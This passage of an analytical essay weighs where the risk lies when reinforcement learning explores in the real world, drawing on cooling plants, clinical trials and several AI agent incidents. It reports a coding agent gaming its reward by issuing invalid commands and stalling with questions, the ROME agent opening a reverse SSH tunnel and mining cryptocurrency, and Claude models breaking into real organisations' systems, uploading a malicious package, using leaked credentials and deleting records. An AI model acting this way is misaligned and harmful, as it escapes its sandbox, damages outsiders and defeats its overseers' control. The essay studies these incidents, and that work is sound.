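Most of these trials take place in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be closed so that a failed program harms nobody. However, a sandbox may not resemble real use, and it may not actually be closed.

#### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, has trained two products on its users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the first, from 2025. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or ignore the suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

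$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make it only when $p$ is above 25 per cent.

Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The training method needs data from the current model, so every 1.5 to 2 hours Cursor released a new version and collected users' responses. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. However, like a pessimistic learner, the model gets no new evidence about suggestions it has stopped making.

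In 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, which is another reason to want a realistic one.

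Each cycle takes about five hours. It turns billions of tokens from real sessions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases it. In a comparison between user groups, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

Training on live users also exposed two flaws in the reward. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected the first flaw by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward after monitoring revealed the problem.

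Both flaws came from a wrong reward rather than a gap in coverage, so more data from the same system would have reinforced them. Working programmers also received some of the broken commands and needless questions during the trials. A bad suggestion in an editor distracts a programmer briefly, and a bad edit by an agent can do more harm, but Cursor's accounts include no figures for harm during training.

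#### The ROME case

A sandbox can also fail to contain an agent's trials. An Alibaba team reported such a failure in *Let It Flow* (2025), its technical report on ROME, an agent that writes software and operates computers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code.

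In the most serious instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This type of outgoing connection lets someone outside reach a computer behind a firewall. The team also observed the agent mining cryptocurrency on the training hardware. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning combined with free use of tools. Its account doesn't establish that cause, since it includes no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning and no evidence that tunnelling or mining earned a higher reward. It also doesn't report how many episodes there were or how much computing time was lost. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes beyond the team's account, which describes unauthorised connections and misuse of hardware but not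 a model that moved itself off Alibaba's servers.

By the team's description, no task needed these trials, so they were not residual exploration. They fit avoidable exploration better, although the agent may have just repeated commands common in its pretraining text. A model can learn from that text how to open a tunnel even if the text never mentions the harm to the network's owner. The first warning came from the firewall, not from anything the team was measuring in training.

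The team then built training and test scenarios around such failures. In one, an ordinary code-editing task steers the agent towards changing protected system files. This resembles the deliberate collisions in Recovery RL, but is safer because the damage is confined to a simulated file system. The scenarios cover the hazards that the team now knows about.

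## Whether the remaining exploration carries most of the risk

Hybrid learning removes many trials, and it is tempting to conclude that most of the danger lies in the trials it can't remove. As an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Offline data leave gaps that matter for the goal.
2. Closing these gaps takes trials in the real world.
3. The actions in the gaps are more dangerous than the recorded ones.
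4. Other sources of harm are smaller.

Therefore, most real-world risk lies in residual exploration.

Strong evidence shows that the recorded data has gaps. Whether filling them requires real trials, and whether those trials are dangerous, depends on the field. The weakest premise is that other sources cause less harm than exploration. That premise is about total harm, while the usual reasons for fearing exploration are about the harm a single trial could do.

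### Danger per trial and total harm

Suppose a program runs 1,000 exploratory trials, each with a 1 per cent chance of harming someone, and makes a million routine decisions, each with a 0.01 per cent chance. Although each exploratory trial is 100 times as likely to cause harm, exploration causes about 10 harms and the routine decisions cause about 100, so exploration accounts for about 9 per cent of the total.

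With $n_e$ exploratory trials of risk $p_e$ and $n_r$ routine decisions of risk $p_r$, exploration causes more than half of the harm only if

$$\frac{p_e}{p_r} > \frac{n_r}{n_e}.$$

In the example, the left side is 100 and the right side is 1,000. The result also depends on the length of the period studied. If the program makes 1,000 routine decisions a day, those decisions take 100 days to cause as much harm as the exploration did. Exploration would therefore account for most of the harm in the first three months, but routine decisions would account for most of it over the first three years.

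Defenders of the claim can reply that many of the routine harms would have happened anyway. If the doctors also harmed 0.01 per cent of their patients, the program's routine decisions add no harm, and nearly all of the added harm comes from exploration. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the program, but the answer then depends heavily on how good the finished policy is. A policy that harms 0.011 per cent of patients adds 10 harms per million decisions, as many as all the exploration, while one that harms 0.009 per cent prevents 10 and offsets the harm from exploration.

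### The strongest case for the claim

These totals treat all harms alike, but exploration looks worse when its harms are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate has to keep trying everything. It can never finally rule out an action, because in some of these environments an action that has always been bad later becomes the best one. If one of the things it tries has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent.

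According to the theorem, any given event, including the agent's destruction, is certain either to happen or to become permanently out of the agent's reach. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause even its own destruction, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before that happened. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

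A hospital's standard is much less demanding. If the hospital wants a policy within 0.01 points of the best and assumes that patients' response to the drug won't change, it can stop after about 25 high doses. The theorem is a good reason not to build an agent that explores without limit, but it is weak evidence about a trial with a fixed budget.

The best argument that exploration carries most of the risk in a limited trial assumes that harm is permanent and that the operators who produced the data were careful. Suppose ten treatments are missing from a hospital's records. Doctors avoid eight because each kills one patient in 20, and skip the other two out of habit. The records don't distinguish the two groups, so an optimistic learner tries each treatment 25 times. Its 200 trials of the dangerous treatments kill about ten patients and teach it what the doctors already knew. If the finished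 policy is as safe as the doctors, nearly all the added harm comes from exploration.

The learner could have avoided these deaths by asking the doctors. But *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, without further assumptions, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations. Their agent asks a mentor what to do whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks less and less often.

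This can take a very long time. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1, and about four million times as many when $n$ is 10. The guarantee also covers only matching the mentor, so the agent can satisfy it without filling the doctors' own gaps.

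### Live tests in cooling systems

Experiments on the cooling plants of large buildings test all four premises. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at two sites. One plant cooled part of a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the reinforcement learning program chose water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run, to minimize energy use. It alternated days with the existing controller, which followed fixed rules.

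Many settings never changed in the old records because the controller always followed the same rules. A critic trained on these records learned to ignore the settings and predicted energy use from the weather and the state of the plant. The team redesigned the critic and eventually trained it only on data from days when the program was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same lack of variety in data-centre records and attributes it to operating and safety limits.

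The gaps in the data also mattered for saving energy, because the old controller kept one target temperature for the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The program often chose a lower target, which made the towers use more energy but saved even more in the chillers. Overall, it used 9 per cent less energy than the old controller on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that these are two field experiments and not a broad, lasting rollout.

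#### Whether closing the gaps took real trials

Luo's team had no accurate simulator, so it had to learn from the plants themselves. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also started from narrow records but ran no exploratory trials. They built physical knowledge into their model, including which cooling units affect which sensors and a symmetry between physical processes running forwards and backwards in time. The resulting policy controlled a production data centre for a total of 2,000 hours and cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent.

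Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always directly comparable, so these percentages don't show that learning without exploration works better. A new policy's first hours are also a kind of trial, because it will choose settings that the records hardly cover. Still, the experiment shows that reliable knowledge of physics can replace some exploration. The simulators and fixed plans described earlier can also reduce the number of real trials.

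Zhan and colleagues report no violations of safety or operating limits in the 2,000 hours. If we treat each hour as independent, the true rate could still be about one violation every four weeks. At that rate, a data centre that runs all year would have about 13 violations, none of them caused by exploration.

#### How dangerous the exploratory actions were

In the plants run by Luo and colleagues, 5 per cent of the program's decisions were exploratory. With a decision every five minutes on alternate days for three months, this comes to roughly 650 exploratory actions per site. Before choosing any action, the program predicted its effects with ten neural networks and rejected it if

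$$\mu_c + \sigma_c > u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a quantity with a limit, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of the ten predictions and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 degrees Fahrenheit. The program could try an action with a prediction of 44 and a spread of 0.5, but not one with a prediction of 43.5 and a spread of 2. When exploring, it was therefore optimistic about energy and pessimistic about the limits.

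Averaged over one of the experiments, the program stayed within its limits about as often as the old controller did. That is reassuring about the program as a whole, but the published figures don't separate exploratory decisions from the rest. If 5 per cent of decisions were exploratory, and those broke a limit 5 per cent of the time while ordinary ones did so 1 per cent of the time, the overall rate would be 1.2 per cent, which would probably be judged comparable. Exploratory decisions could therefore have been five times as likely to break a limit without anyone noticing, although they would still have caused only about a fifth of the violations.

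Safeguards at the plants also limited the harm a bad action could do. The old controller took over whenever the program broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable action, and staff could switch the program off at any time. Many settings were missing from the records because a fixed rule had never varied them, so their absence is little evidence of whether they were dangerous.

This evidence probably makes exploration look safer than it would be elsewhere, because operators who fear exploration don't allow it. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the risk of unsafe temperatures as a reason for training offline with a simulator. That choice is sensible, but it means we can't learn from Meta's data centres how much harm exploration would have done.

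### Health trials and robots

Exploration can be quite safe when every available action is acceptable. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send the user a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the main trial had 79 participants for 70 days each, or about 11,000 decisions.

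The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which chooses an action with a probability that reflects how likely it is to be the better one. If the software can't compute this probability, it sends a message with probability one half. This fallback is pure exploration, and it would make no sense as a way to choose between two doses of a blood thinner for a hospital patient.

Trella and colleagues prepared for the harm of sending too many messages, which can burden people until they ignore them or leave the trial, and of sending too few, which deprives people of the benefit. Staff checked the number of messages every day against an upper and a lower threshold. The team also planned for faults unrelated to exploration, such as a numerical error that produces a wrong policy or an app that drains the phone's battery.

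Thompson sampling has no separate exploration phase, so analysts can't count the harms of exploration separately. But the algorithm stores the probability it used for each decision, so they could compare near-random decisions with near-certain ones. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) already uses the trial's data to re-examine the algorithm's design and behaviour.

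In drug treatment, researchers have mostly avoided exploring on patients. The insulin-dosing system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* learned by interacting with a model of patients and then treated 16 people in hospital. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe low blood sugar. The result is promising for a first trial, but there was no control group, and zero cases among 16 patients is consistent with a risk of up to 17 per cent per patient. The trial also didn't test how dangerous it would be for a system to learn insulin doses on real patients.

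Among the robot experiments described earlier, the FOSP test by Cao and colleagues comes closest to counting violations in each phase. At roughly the rates they measured, 60 practice attempts would cause about 25 violations, and the finished policy would cause about as many in its next 100 attempts. The test was a small laboratory one, but the policy was even more dangerous before it practised online than while it was still learning.

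### Harm from other sources

A finished policy can do badly on people unlike those in its data. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin policy trained offline on 5,228 patients. On 920 patients in the internal test set, its estimated reward was 1.29 points above the clinicians'. On 649 patients from an external dataset, the advantage shrank to 0.39. These are estimates from records, so nobody was harmed. But a policy can lose most of its advantage this way without exploring, and a hospital that used it would repeat its errors with every similar patient.

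Avoidable exploration is easy to confuse with residual exploration because the patient receives the same untried dose in both cases. In the earlier two-dose clinic, the critic's errors led to unnecessary high doses. Better methods can prevent much of this. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one cooling system had far fewer thermal violations with imitation learning followed by correction of unsafe actions than with penalties in the reward. If another method can avoid those violations, they were not needed to close a coverage gap. Counting all harm during online learning as the result of residual exploration would therefore overstate how much of the risk it carries.

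#### Wrong rewards and limits

A reward or limit can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues had to turn building managers' knowledge into 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The managers had never had to state their requirements this precisely. Some limits contradicted each other, and some were so tight that even the old controller broke them.

Those mistakes were easy to notice. A limit that someone forgot to specify would be more dangerous, because the program could exceed it every day without registering a violation. Further trials wouldn't correct this, since they would only confirm that the setting saves energy. Cursor's coding agent had a similar problem when it learned to issue invalid commands to avoid a penalty.

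In recommender systems, a badly chosen reward may well be a greater risk than exploration. Showing someone an unfamiliar video to see whether they like it usually wastes a few seconds at most. But if the service rewards viewing time and some people watch most when they are upset, the finished policy will keep showing them upsetting videos. That error affects every recommendation the policy makes, while exploration might affect one in a hundred. This argument is based on how such systems work, and data from a real service could overturn it if the exploratory items included seriously harmful ones.

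#### Changes after training

The environment can change too. In the cooling plants, chillers lost efficiency as dirt and minerals built up, then improved abruptly after cleaning. Temperature sensors also drifted, and at one point a chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The program learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees so that the main sensor would show 45, the permitted maximum. This was the right response if the main sensor was accurate, but if it was the faulty one, the water would have been too warm even though the main sensor showed a permitted temperature.

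Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Offline-Online Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Wireless Resource Management*, warn that random exploration early in training can give users of a wireless network poor service, and that a policy trained offline can perform worse when conditions differ from those in its data. Their experiments used simulated networks, so they don't establish which problem would affect more users. But some exploration can reduce harm when the environment changes, because a learner that has stopped exploring may never discover that an action it once rejected has become the better one.

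People can also misuse language models deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, scams and surveillance. The people running these operations intended the harm, so it would remain even if the models never explored again.

### The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

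The clearest recent cases of AI agents harming outsiders happened during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), also from Anthropic, examines what went wrong.

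All four incidents occurred in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic counts seven runs because one model attacked the same target in four of them. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded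 user data and deleted records.

The runs were meant to measure what the models could do, not to gather experience for learning. Attacking a real company was not needed to fill any gap in data coverage. The incidents fit the description of a finished policy failing in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

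The configuration error alone doesn't explain the harm. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, which Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only 1 per cent of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. It gave up its original method of uploading the package only after an unambiguous statement that the system was live.

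Training may have contributed to this behaviour. Anthropic found similar biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning runs, but the pattern didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single cause. Even if training caused the behaviour, the harm came later, when the model used what it had learned.

The company also searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, for other cases. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is some evidence against the claim, because the search covered both training and testing, and the worst cases came from testing. But it doesn't compare rates, which would require the number of transcripts from each activity and a count of the less serious incidents. Training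 environments may also have been better isolated. Isolation can fail during training too, as it did when Alibaba's ROME agent opened an unauthorised connection and mined cryptocurrency.

A safety test is arguably a kind of exploration, since developers put a model in an unfamiliar situation to find out what it will do, and testers need the same precautions as anyone who runs dangerous trials. But counting tests as residual exploration would change the claim, because a developer would need them even for a model trained entirely on old data. A closed network would have prevented these four incidents, but not every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

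### The cost of not exploring

A hospital that refuses to explore keeps its current treatment, which may also harm people. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this dilemma with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. An agent that avoids every unfamiliar action may escape disaster, but it gives up any chance of the better outcome.

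Suppose the low dose leads to a serious complication in 6 per cent of type B patients. The high dose would lower this to 2 per cent or raise it to 20 per cent, and the doctors consider both equally likely. If the clinic gives the high dose to 100 patients, it should expect 11 complications, five more than with the low dose. If the high dose turns out to be better, the clinic can then use it for everyone and prevent 400 complications among the next 10,000 type B patients. Since the chance of this is one half, the expected number of complications prevented is 200.

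Refusing to run a trial would look safe in the clinic's records, because all 600 complications among those 10,000 patients would count as ordinary results of the usual treatment rather than as results of the decision not to run the trial. This way of counting also makes exploration look worse than it is, because the complications that occur in a trial are easier to count than those it later prevents.

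The clinic must still tell patients about the risk and get their agreement, because the patients who bear it are not the ones who benefit most. The calculation depends on the doctors' estimate that the two outcomes are equally likely, which they can't confirm from the log. If the high dose had only a 2 per cent chance of being better, the trial would be expected to prevent 8 complications but cause more than 13. If the bad outcome were a disaster for the whole hospital, perhaps no number of later successes would make up for it.

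The clinic can reduce the expected harm by stopping the trial as soon as six patients have had complications. If the high dose is harmful, this happens after about 30 patients, so the trial causes about four more complications than the usual treatment would, instead of 14. If the high dose is better, the chance of stopping by mistake is below 2 per cent, and the 100 patients have about four fewer complications than usual. The expected number of extra complications over the whole trial falls from five to almost none. But this works only if complications appear quickly. If they take months to develop, all 100 patients may have received the high dose before the clinic learns of the sixth case.
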